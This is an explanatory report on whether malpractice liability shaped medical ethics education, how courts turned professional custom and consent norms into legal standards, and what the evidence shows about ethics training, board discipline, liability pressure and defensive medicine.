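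There is no clear evidence that fear of lawsuits made ethics teaching compulsory, though it may have influenced what programmes taught about consent. Internal medicine and paediatrics required ethics education before surgery and obstetrics, which are sued more often. If liability had been the main motive, the most frequently sued specialties should have moved first. By 2003 the ACGME expected residents in every specialty to show a commitment to ethical principles on consent, confidentiality, withholding care and business practices.

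### Practising doctors

The clearest link between liability and ethics teaching is in Massachusetts, which passed a Medical Malpractice Act in 1986, in the middle of the second insurance crisis. The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Medical Malpractice Analysis* (2004) describes the Act as a response to large increases in the number and cost of claims. The Act made the board, which licenses the state's doctors, collect information on malpractice payments, and it required courts, insurers, hospitals and doctors to send the board reports.

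By about 1990 the board also required doctors to study how to avoid malpractice. Its undated guide for doctors, *Frequently-Asked Questions About Continuing Medical Education*, names Michael Dukakis, who left office in January 1991, as governor, and its worked examples involve licences that lapse or come up for renewal between 1989 and 1991. Doctors had to complete 100 hours of continuing medical education every two years, including at least ten hours of "risk management study", and certify under penalty of perjury that they had done so.

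Risk management study had to include malpractice prevention. Medical ethics was optional (the study "may include" it), as were quality assurance, relations with patients and legal issues in medicine. Doctors could earn credit by serving on a hospital ethics committee or by testifying as an expert in a malpractice case to which they were not a party. They could also earn it by listening to an audio digest from the Risk Management Foundation of the Harvard Medical Institutions, which had helped the board with the guide.

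The requirement's legal basis was a board regulation, 243 CMR 2.06(5). It is less clear when the requirement began, or whether the 1986 Act required the board to create it. In its 2004 account, the board links the Act to the reporting duties and does not mention courses. The Act and the course requirement were probably part of the same response to malpractice claims, but the firm evidence shows only that the requirement was in force by about 1990.

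Risk management has since become a larger share of what doctors must study. The board's *Guidelines for Fulfilling the Continuing Medical Education (CME) Requirements* (2018), last amended in April 2024, require only 50 credits in each licensing cycle, but ten must still be in risk management. The regulations define this as "instruction in medical malpractice prevention" and include medical ethics in it, so the board officially treats ethics as one way to prevent malpractice. But doctors can fill all ten credits with other topics, including up to seven credits on physician wellness or burnout.

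Washington State did less. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1527* (1991), the state's continuing education rules did not mention courses on managing liability risk. The new law, which passed both houses with no votes against, directed the medical board to let approved courses of this kind count towards the existing requirement, but did not make them compulsory. The report does not mention ethics.

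Liability therefore explains more about what practising doctors must study than about the requirements at any earlier stage of a career. In Massachusetts, it explains why doctors must study malpractice prevention and why ethics counts towards the total, but neither state's rule on risk management required practising doctors to study ethics.

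## How does malpractice law give professional norms legal force?

A malpractice suit can give legal force to textbooks, codes of ethics and hospital habits, which are not themselves law. For most of the twentieth century, American courts decided whether a doctor was careless by comparing the doctor's conduct with what other doctors did, which let the profession set much of its own legal standard. Courts have since taken back some of that power, most clearly over what doctors must tell their patients.

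### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose someone slips on ice and goes to a clinic with a painful wrist. The doctor straps it up without ordering an X-ray, and the wrist turns out to be broken.

A doctor who takes on a patient with an injured wrist owes that patient a duty of care. If the doctor misses a fracture, the patient must show a breach, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of care by not ordering an X-ray. Causation is often harder to prove. If the bone would have healed badly even with prompt treatment, the claim fails because the missed X-ray made no difference. The patient must also show damage, such as a stiff hand or lost wages. If the wrist had only been bruised, the doctor might have been just as careless but would owe no compensation.

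Few jurors know when a sore wrist needs an X-ray, so the patient usually needs another doctor to testify as an expert on what the standard of care was and how the defendant fell short of it. The defence calls its own experts, and the jury decides whom to believe. If the patient can't find an expert, the judge will usually end the case before it reaches the jury.

### Customary care

In most negligence cases, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews could have heard the forecast and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

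Doctors came to enjoy a different rule. According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, courts held them to ordinary care at the start of the twentieth century and began to defer to medical custom as the profession's status rose. Judges doubted that jurors could evaluate medical methods for themselves, and they trusted doctors to put patients before profit. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court used that trust to explain why doctors could set their own legal standard and car engineers could not. (Software engineers have not generally won this privilege either.)

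A California appeal court gave medical custom great weight in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo was paralysed from the waist down after doctors injected a dye into his aorta for an X-ray. They used 50 cc in two injections, though the manufacturer's brochure described 10 to 15 cc as adequate. Several doctors testified that larger doses were customary, and no expert called the amount improper. The court ruled that a jury could consider the brochure but that it did not set the standard of care. It also held that departing from the manufacturer's advice was not an experiment if respected local doctors customarily did so.

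Under a strict custom rule, a doctor who does what colleagues do is not liable, even if they are all wrong. A 2017 Wisconsin decision held that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". This may help explain why Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that liability had at most a modest effect on the quality of care.

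Doctors who abandon a discredited treatment before their colleagues do also take a legal risk. If a patient does badly, an expert can truthfully testify that the doctor departed from normal practice. University doctors have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack". The worst outdated custom Peters cites is the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Cancer doctors were so sure of its benefits that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades.

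Custom is also hard to prove. An expert rarely knows what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and many courts let experts simply say whether the care was acceptable.

### When a whole profession is careless

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent even though they had followed the standard practice of their profession. They had treated Barbara Helling for years before they tested her for glaucoma, which can destroy sight by raising the pressure inside the eye. By then she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court ruled against the doctors because the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and could have saved her sight.

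The weakness of this approach is that the judges saw one patient with damaged eyes, but not the thousands of healthy people whom doctors would now have to test. But the alternative is to accept any omission that enough doctors share. The Wyoming Supreme Court rejected that alternative in 1981, holding that doctors could not excuse negligence by showing that others practised "the same kind of negligence".

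By 2000, according to Peters, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had adopted a "reasonable physician" test, which compares a doctor's conduct with what a reasonable doctor would have done. Together they made up about 40 per cent of the states. Other states kept the language of custom but did not always apply it strictly.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, has moved the same way. It approved a new restatement of malpractice law in May 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). The restatement defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Custom remains important evidence, but a jury may decide that a common practice is obsolete. Peters,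 who advised the drafters, had expected defence lawyers to object, but the objections came from critics on the patients' side, who thought the early drafts still favoured custom too heavily.

The new test leaves a lot of power with doctors, because the standard is now what they consider competent instead of what they usually do. A patient like Helling might still lose if no eye doctor were willing to call the usual practice incompetent.

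Research on verdicts gives little support to the fear that jurors favour patients. In the studies that Peters reviews, patients won only about half of the cases that independent medical reviewers thought they should win, and 10 to 20 per cent of those the reviewers considered weak.

### Consent before 1972

Courts moved furthest from custom on informed consent. Mary Schloendorff agreed to be put under ether so that doctors at a New York hospital could examine a lump. By her account she told them not to operate, but they removed it. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable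 for wrongs its doctors committed.

Other courts had already treated unauthorised surgery as battery, so the case mattered more for Cardozo's words than for any new duty. Both before and after it, doctors had to tell the patient what the procedure was and get permission, but they usually did not have to mention its risks.

As late as 1955, a North Carolina patient lost a suit against his surgeon because no expert had testified that the surgeon was negligent. The patient had lost the use of an arm, and he said the surgeon had called the operation simple. The state's supreme court ruled against him even though it thought the failure to explain the risks might have been a mistake.

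*Salgo* extended the duty to risks two years later. Salgo's doctors admitted they had not explained the dangers of the X-ray procedure. The California court held that a doctor must not withhold facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", or play down known dangers to obtain it. But it gave doctors discretion over how much to say, since a full list of remote risks might frighten a patient out of useful surgery. The American College of Surgeons had filed a brief on behalf of one of the doctors.

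The Kansas Supreme Court set out how to judge that discretion in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). Irma Natanson had radioactive cobalt treatment as a precaution after a radical mastectomy, and it injured her. Her radiologist, Dr Kline, knew the treatment could cause this kind of injury but told her nothing about the danger.

The court ruled that, in the absence of an emergency, Kline had to make a reasonable disclosure of the treatment's nature, its probable consequences and the dangers he knew of. But he had to make only the disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make under the same or similar circumstances". The ruling therefore required doctors to discuss risks and left their profession largely to decide which ones. The Kansas Medical Society backed the defendants' request for a rehearing, but the judges refused it in a short second opinion, the Supreme Court of Kansas' *Natanson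 v. Kline* (1960).

### Canterbury v. Spence

In 1959, a neurosurgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. Spence knew that about one per cent of these operations led to paralysis but did not tell Canterbury. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury slipped off his hospital bed while trying to urinate with nobody there to help, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Nine years later he still walked on crutches.

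Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medical practice, because it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case without sending it to the jury, largely because Canterbury had no medical expert. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

At the time, most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose defined it by what doctors customarily told patients. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, given how much patients differ, and suspected that experts who described one were often giving their own opinions. Its more basic objection was that the choice belonged to the patient. A surgeon is trained to judge how likely paralysis is, but not whether a young man should accept that risk to be rid of back pain.

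Doctors in the District of Columbia had to disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding. They also had to describe the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing. They could stay silent in an emergency, or if the information itself would seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

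The court still required a patient to have an expert establish how large the risk was and whether the treatment had caused the injury. But ordinary witnesses could show that the doctor had not mentioned the risk, and the jury could decide without expert help whether a one per cent chance of paralysis mattered.

Patients still had to prove causation by showing that a prudent person in their position would have refused the treatment if told of the risk. The court rejected a test based only on the patient's own word, because someone already injured may sincerely but wrongly believe that they would have refused. Many states never adopted the *Canterbury* rule, and American law on disclosure remains divided.

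### Montgomery and the profession's own guidance

British courts deferred to doctors for longer. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what the doctor did, even if other doctors disagreed. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords broadly applied this test to warnings about risk. But doctors had to answer direct questions truthfully, and a judge could still find a doctor negligent for not giving a warning that was obviously needed.

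The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a birth in Scotland in 1999. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which makes large babies more likely. Diabetic mothers faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk because she thought that the chance of grave harm was very small and that most women who were told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he developed cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him.

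Montgomery lost in the Scottish courts because experts for the health board supported McLellan's decision not to warn her of the risk. Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size, but the judges held that this was not a specific question about risk. The Supreme Court found that approach unfair to the patients who knew least, because they would not know what to ask.

The UK Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour and dropped the Bolam test for advice about risk, though not for diagnosis and treatment. English courts had already largely stopped using it for such advice. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, as in *Canterbury*, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The second test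 came from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and whose surgeon had not warned her of a risk to the other.

The profession's published ethical guidance supported Montgomery better than its expert witnesses had. The General Medical Council (GMC) took part in the appeal, and the judges quoted its guidance at length. In the 2008 version, the GMC told doctors to disclose any risk of a serious adverse outcome, however small. The 1998 version, in force when Montgomery was pregnant, was broadly similar, but nobody had mentioned it in the Scottish courts. So although the official norm favoured disclosure, the Bolam test gave legal protection to doctors who stayed silent, because respectable experts defended that practice.

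The Supreme Court used the GMC's guidance, along with human rights law and patients' easier access to information, as evidence that medical practice had changed. But it did not let the guidance define the duty. The judges wrote that responsibility for deciding the extent of patients' rights lay with the courts, "not with the medical professions".

### Anaesthesia in the 1980s

Anaesthetists, by contrast, tightened the legal standard themselves, knowing that courts would enforce it. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports that in the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 per cent of payments for injuries. The figures at Harvard's teaching hospitals were similar, and insurance premiums were rising sharply.

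In 1984 the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) started several safety programmes, including a study of closed claims, meaning malpractice claims that insurers had finished handling. Severe anaesthetic accidents were too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own. Insurers had files from many hospitals, containing medical records, witness statements, expert reviews and the cost of each case. Volunteer anaesthetists reviewed these files at the insurers' offices.

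The first 900 claims included 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the rest had permanent brain damage, even though staff had managed the emergencies appropriately by the standards of the time. The researchers concluded that doctors should give adrenaline earlier. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, attributed far more claims, 522 of 1,541, to breathing problems and judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72 per cent of the injuries.

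Harvard acted before most of these results were available. In *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues explain that questions from Harvard's malpractice insurer led the anaesthesia department to form a risk management committee. In 1985 it set mandatory standards for nine hospitals, and the article made them public the next year. The ASA adopted a national version in October 1986.

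The national standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic, which some anaesthetists had not always done. Staff had to monitor the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature, and any ventilator needed a disconnection alarm. Pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen through a sensor on the skin, became compulsory in a later revision.

Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, says that both committees deliberately called their rules "standards of care" rather than "guidelines" or "recommendations", so that an anaesthetist who wilfully broke one and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court. Many anaesthetists already followed similar practices, and the standards put legal pressure on the rest to do the same.

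### Did the standards prevent injuries?

Liability clearly contributed to the anaesthesia standards, since the people who wrote them cited rising claims and premiums as a reason at the time. It is less certain how many injuries the standards prevented.

Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, later reviewed about a million anaesthetics given at its hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Ten of the 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia happened before the standards took effect, but Islam and Auerbach note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the difference was not statistically significant.

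Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn considers this a form of proof, because insurers don't cut prices without a financial reason. The fall is good evidence that insurers expected to pay less, but it doesn't show why. Premiums were also unusually high in 1986, during a national insurance crisis.

The claims themselves are a better clue to whether monitoring worked. Death and brain damage made up 56 per cent of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s and 31 per cent in the early 1990s. Injuries from inadequate ventilation, which monitors can detect, became less common among the severe claims. Injuries from difficulty placing a breathing tube, which monitors would not be expected to prevent, stayed fairly constant. This is what one would expect if monitoring worked. But Cheney warns that claims data cannot prove it, because nobody knows how many anaesthetics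 were given in total, and a rise in minor claims would also reduce the share of severe ones.

The least encouraging result came from the strongest study design, a randomised trial. Among its 20,802 surgical patients, doctors using pulse oximetry detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had no fewer deaths or complications. The trial may still have been too small to detect an effect on such rare accidents, and it tested one device rather than the full standards. Safer drugs and better training could also explain some of the improvement. The standards probably prevented some injuries, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

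The anaesthetists tried to stop patients from being starved of oxygen by setting technical rules about attention and equipment. This episode did not lead to ethics courses either.

### What insurers and hospitals add

Malpractice insurance weakens the threat of a lawsuit, because the insurer normally pays the damages. But it also gives the insurer a financial reason to prevent the next claim, and the insurer can use past claims to decide where to start. Harvard's insurer, CRICO, later used lower premiums to encourage training. According to a letter from people involved in the work, PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, anaesthetists who take a one-day course in handling simulated emergencies and complete some shorter activities pay 35 per cent less for cover than those who don't. CRICO introduced similar incentives for obstetricians.

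Hospitals can make a standard compulsory for everyone who works there, as Harvard's hospitals did a year before the national society acted. They can also be held liable themselves. Canterbury sued the hospital as well as Spence because its staff had left him unattended in a bed without a side rail. In *Salgo*, the court held that the surgeon who ordered the X-ray was not liable for the hospital team's mistakes if he neither took part nor had the right to direct the team. The hospital employed the team, so a claim over the team's mistakes was a claim against the hospital.

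## Do ethics training, discipline and liability change how doctors behave?

Ethics courses usually improve what students and doctors know about ethics and how confident they feel, at least for a while. Researchers have seldom checked whether the courses change how doctors treat patients. Medical boards can protect the public by removing dangerous doctors, but they often act late. Most studies find no link between greater malpractice pressure and better care, although care may improve when the law sets a higher standard of care.

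### What ethics courses improve

*Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of ethics teaching for medical students, residents and the senior doctors who teach them. Nineteen studies reported a statistically significant improvement in knowledge, confidence, attitudes or behaviour. Four found no improvement and three had mixed results. Lectures, case discussions and role play each succeeded in some studies, and none clearly worked best.

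The evidence is weaker than the count of 19 out of 26 makes it look. One of the 19 studies found an improvement on only one of its six scales, and another gave no statistics. Only 11 of the 26 had a comparison group, and only five assigned people to groups at random. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether students learned from the course or from another few months in a hospital. Many participants were volunteers, who probably cared about ethics already.

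Eight of the studies tested people again months or years later. The benefit lasted in four and disappeared in three, while the eighth had mixed results.

These studies also provide little evidence about conduct towards patients. Twenty-one used questionnaires, most of which the researchers had written themselves, and 13 used knowledge tests. Two used a staged clinical examination, in which students typically deal with an actor playing a patient. Some researchers checked patients' charts, which comes closer to measuring real conduct. But a chart can record that a doctor discussed consent without showing whether the patient understood.

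Newer research has much the same problem. González-Blázquez, Ruiz-Hontangas and López-Mora (2024), in *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, reviewed 27 recent studies and concluded that training improves knowledge and attitudes, but only two were controlled experiments. In one of the others, a university in Pakistan taught bioethics through a mobile app, and the average test score rose from 9.3 to 10.4. Sixty-seven students took the first test but only 29 took the second, so some of the rise may be due to less keen students dropping out.

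*The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years* (Yin, Wei and Zheng, 2026) sorts 145 papers by subject and places only three under moral behaviour. It uses the psychologist James Rest's model, which divides moral action into noticing an ethical problem, judging what is right, caring enough to put it first, and doing it. Classroom teaching mostly helps with noticing and judging. A student may do both well and still keep quiet when a senior doctor misleads a patient.

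Even careful evaluations of ethics training tend not to measure its effects on real patients. *Training pediatric residents on navigating moral events in contemporary ethical practice* describes a course whose designers wanted to measure residents' reactions, learning, behaviour and results. They assessed behaviour with a staged examination, and results by comparing what residents wrote about the experience before and after the course. They acknowledged that this comparison did not directly measure any effect on patients.

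### Moral reasoning in medical school

Several studies suggest that students get worse at moral reasoning during medical school. In *Exploring moral competence regression*, Zielina, Škoda and colleagues (2024) tested 685 students at two Czech medical schools. First-year students averaged 29.4 out of 100, and fifth-year students averaged 21.9.

The students took the Moral Competence Test, which presents two stories. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that managers are spying on them. In the other, a doctor gives a dying woman a fatal dose of morphine at her request. Students rate six arguments for and six against each decision. They score well if their ratings follow the moral quality of the arguments, whichever side the arguments support. A student who accepts every argument for one side and rejects every argument for the other gets a low score.

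The Czech researchers tested different people in the first and fifth years, so nobody knows what the fifth-year students would have scored in their first year. The gap may reflect a difference between the two intakes rather than a decline.

They also tested first-year students before and after a compulsory ethics course of seven and a half hours, which included case discussions and recorded performances by storytellers. Students liked the course, but their average score went from 28.6 to 27.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because the tests were anonymous, the researchers could not match each student's two scores, which made a small effect harder to detect.

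A later Czech study makes it less likely that the gap is due only to age. In *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students*, Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to 620 medical students and 97 psychology students. The two groups scored about the same in the first year, but in the fifth year the psychology students scored 0.56 standard deviations higher, a medium-sized difference. This suggests that something about medical education contributes to the gap, though the psychology group was small and the study again compared different students in each year.

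*Moral competency of students at a german medical school* (Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same two year groups twice, a year apart. The older group took the school's main ethics module between the surveys, and its average score fell from 29.8 to 27.8. The younger group did not take the module, and its average score fell from 34.7 to 33.4. The module does not seem to have helped, but there is little sign that it did harm. The first survey was on paper and the second was online because of the pandemic, but this probably matters little, since the later Czech study found no significant difference between the two formats.

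*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (Hren, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) also reported a decline, in Croatia, using a different test. But *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students* (Murrell, 2014) analysed 165 responses from medical students in the United States and found no significant difference between year groups. Teaching can sometimes raise scores. The first Czech paper cites a Polish study in which 115 healthcare students gained 6.4 points after training that included a simulated patient and guided reflection.

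Nadolny and colleagues point out that rating arguments is a much narrower skill than handling an ethical problem in a hospital. A low score is therefore not a sign that someone will be a dishonest doctor. The studies give good reason to doubt that a short course improves moral reasoning, but they do not show that older students treat patients worse.

### The hidden curriculum

Students also learn from how senior doctors behave and from the customs and hierarchy of the hospital. Educators call this the hidden curriculum. Common explanations for falling test scores include the hidden curriculum, stress, cynicism and declining empathy, but the Czech and German studies did not test any of them.

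In *Raising professionalism concerns as a medical student*, a fourth-year student recalls seeing a doctor shout at a depressed, crying patient for not giving up smoking. Students knew they should not copy such behaviour, but they found it harder to judge smaller lapses by doctors they admired. The same student said she sometimes understood the need to be abrupt with a patient.

A whole institution can teach students bad ethics through the practices it allows. Doctors once routinely performed gynaecological examinations on women under anaesthesia without their consent. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) reports that some institutions still allow this. A student there could pass a test on informed consent and then watch senior doctors ignore it.

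The hidden curriculum can also be good. Students who watch a doctor take time with a frightened patient may learn more about respect than they would from a lecture. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 papers. Of these, 27 described at least one benefit, such as a stronger professional identity or more empathy, and 17 described at least one harm, such as deference to authority or emotional detachment. The review set out to cover qualitative research, so its counts show which effects researchers discuss, not how common or strong those effects are.

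Students learn so much from senior doctors that it makes sense to train the senior doctors as well. Moreira and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, and only two included training for senior doctors. They argue that hospitals also need to change, because a doctor with too little time and an unsupportive manager will struggle to set a good example.

### Warning signs in medical school

The best-known study of medical discipline, *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005), compared the student files of 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined with those of 469 who had no disciplinary record. All had attended one of three medical schools, and the researchers matched the groups by school and graduation year. They then searched the files for criticism of the doctors' conduct as students, without knowing which doctors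 the boards had disciplined.

They found unprofessional behaviour in the files of 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others. After adjusting for factors such as grades and specialty, they calculated that the odds of later discipline were about three times as high for students who had behaved unprofessionally (odds ratio 3.0). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 4.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Poor grades in the first two years and low admission test scores also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

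The strongest warning sign was repeated irresponsibility, such as attending clinic unreliably or failing to follow up on a patient's care. It multiplied the odds of discipline by 8.5, but only 24 doctors fell into this group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 40. Students who repeatedly failed to accept criticism or improve had about three times the usual odds.

Papadakis and colleagues write that schools must teach professionalism, but their study did not test teaching. Because they matched doctors by school and graduation year, both groups had probably taken much the same courses. More than half had graduated before 1980, several years before the LCME required any ethics teaching. A student who keeps missing clinic probably already knows that patients depend on attendance. The results therefore give schools a reason to record students' conduct, help those who struggle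 and hold back those who do not improve, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to add an ethics course.

Screening also has limits. At the time of the study, boards disciplined about 0.3 per cent of American doctors a year. If they disciplined a different 0.3 per cent every year for 30 years, the total would be 9 per cent. If the study's percentages also applied to all doctors, about a fifth would have had a record of unprofessional behaviour as students, and only about one in six of those would ever be disciplined. Screening would also miss most of the doctors who were later disciplined, since 61 per cent of them had no such record. A bad report is therefore a good reason for closer supervision, but not for automatic expulsion.

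### How well medical boards act

Disciplinary records also miss doctors who should have been punished. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's medical board that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was harming patients with drugs they did not need. A year later the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. In fact, Fata was deliberately diagnosing cancer in people who did not have it and giving them chemotherapy. He continued until 2013, when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut down his practice. He received a 45-year prison sentence.

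Texas took even longer to stop Philip Leonard, a neurologist whom at least 17 patients accused of sexual misconduct. The state board first received a report about him in 2002, temporarily suspended his licence in 2003, and then barred him from seeing female patients for ten years. A former board president said that the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal. Leonard was allowed to treat women again in 2014. A male patient complained about him the next year, and he lost his licence in 2018.

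McIntosh and colleagues, who recount both cases, also give broader figures. Boards discipline about 0.5 per cent of doctors a year and impose a severe penalty, such as suspension or loss of licence, on about 0.1 per cent. In a study of 280 cases of very serious wrongdoing, 97 per cent involved repeated, intentional acts, and in at least 20 per cent someone had ignored a report. Between 20 and 39 per cent of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing later practised again, depending on the type of offence, and some moved to another state first.

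Boards differ widely in how often they impose severe penalties. They do so more often when they have enough money and staff, are independent of state government and include members who are not doctors. A higher rate does not prove that a board makes better decisions, but the Leonard case shows how a small budget can lead to a weak decision.

It is unclear how far the threat of discipline deters other doctors. McIntosh and colleagues think that publicising penalties could deter some, but they note that most of the worst offenders act for money or sexual gratification. Taking away a doctor's licence can protect patients even if no other doctor hears about it. To protect patients this way, a board has to take complaints seriously and investigate them quickly.

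### Malpractice pressure and quality of care

Supporters of malpractice law often argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by reviewing 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. The studies looked for a link between quality of care and liability pressure, using measures such as insurance premiums, the number of paid claims and state limits on damages.

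| Outcome | Studies | No association found | Limited or partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row of the table. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Most of the studies covered only hospitals, so they provide little evidence about family doctors' practices.

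*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial by Sage and Underhill published with the review, accepts this answer but questions how much it settles. Its most important objection is that high liability pressure may be a result of poor care, because careless doctors attract more claims. Of the 37 studies, 21 used a measure of liability pressure that included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. If the threat of lawsuits also makes doctors more careful, the two effects could cancel out, and a study would find no link between liability and quality of care.

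They also argue that lawsuits send doctors a confusing signal. Many patients injured by negligence never sue, and some patients sue over care that was not negligent. Doctors often know little about the law in their own state and rely on rumours and anecdotes, so a new limit on damages is unlikely to change their behaviour.

Sage and Underhill give good reasons not to treat the review as proof that liability has no effect, but they offer no evidence that liability works. They also warn that blame can make doctors less open about mistakes and weaken their other motives for doing good work, such as concern for patients.

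The US military comes closer to a test of no liability at all, because doctors who treat active-duty patients on military bases are immune from malpractice suits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes a study that found no evidence that this immunity affected a range of birth outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors are careful because they fear lawsuits, though childbirth in a military hospital may not be typical of medicine as a whole.

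### When the legal standard rises

Most reforms in this research change how much a negligent doctor may have to pay, but a few states have changed what counts as negligence. Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital records to compare the two approaches and found evidence that care may improve when the law holds doctors to a higher clinical standard. Limits on damages did not seem to make care worse.

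Courtemanche and Garuccio add that preventable complications and injuries to mothers during childbirth fell in areas where care had been relatively poor, while areas with better care showed no detectable change. We would expect this pattern if the customary care standard gives doctors in the weaker areas little legal reason to improve. A stricter standard gives them a reason, much as the anaesthetists' monitoring rules did in the 1980s.

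However, Frakes and Jena found no evidence that care got worse when states changed the law in ways that arguably tolerated lower standards. If doctors simply did the minimum the law required, care should have declined. Doctors who have learned to give better care may keep doing so, or the effect may have been too small to detect. The case for raising standards is promising but rests largely on one study.

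### Defensive medicine

Fear of lawsuits can also change care without improving it. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment, or avoid risky patients and procedures, mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit.

Many doctors admit to practising defensive medicine. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reports a survey of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, in which 95 per cent said they had done so at least once in their careers. About 80 per cent had ordered unnecessary tests, and the same share had avoided high-risk patients. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites an estimate that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise defensively in some form. These figures show that the practice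 is common, but not how much care it affects, because a doctor who ordered one needless scan in 20 years counts the same as one who orders them every day.

Changes in the law give a better idea of how much liability affects doctors' behavior. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on reforms that limit malpractice suits. The most studied reform is a cap on damages for pain and suffering. On balance, these caps reduced total care and spending without clearly making patients worse off. In individual studies, doctors performed fewer heart procedures and prescribed fewer antibiotics. If patients do just as well with less treatment, some of the earlier treatment was probably unnecessary.

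Results were mixed for scans and laboratory tests, the classic examples of defensive medicine. Legal immunity in the military reduced testing, but another study found that caps increased spending on imaging for older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. The review found no clear effect on caesareans and similar procedures. Across all the reforms, it counted ten findings of fewer such procedures, ten of more and 30 of no detectable change.

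Caps may also put patients at some risk. One study in the review found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after states introduced caps, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. The review reports these unfavourable results even though it was supported by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in fewer lawsuits.

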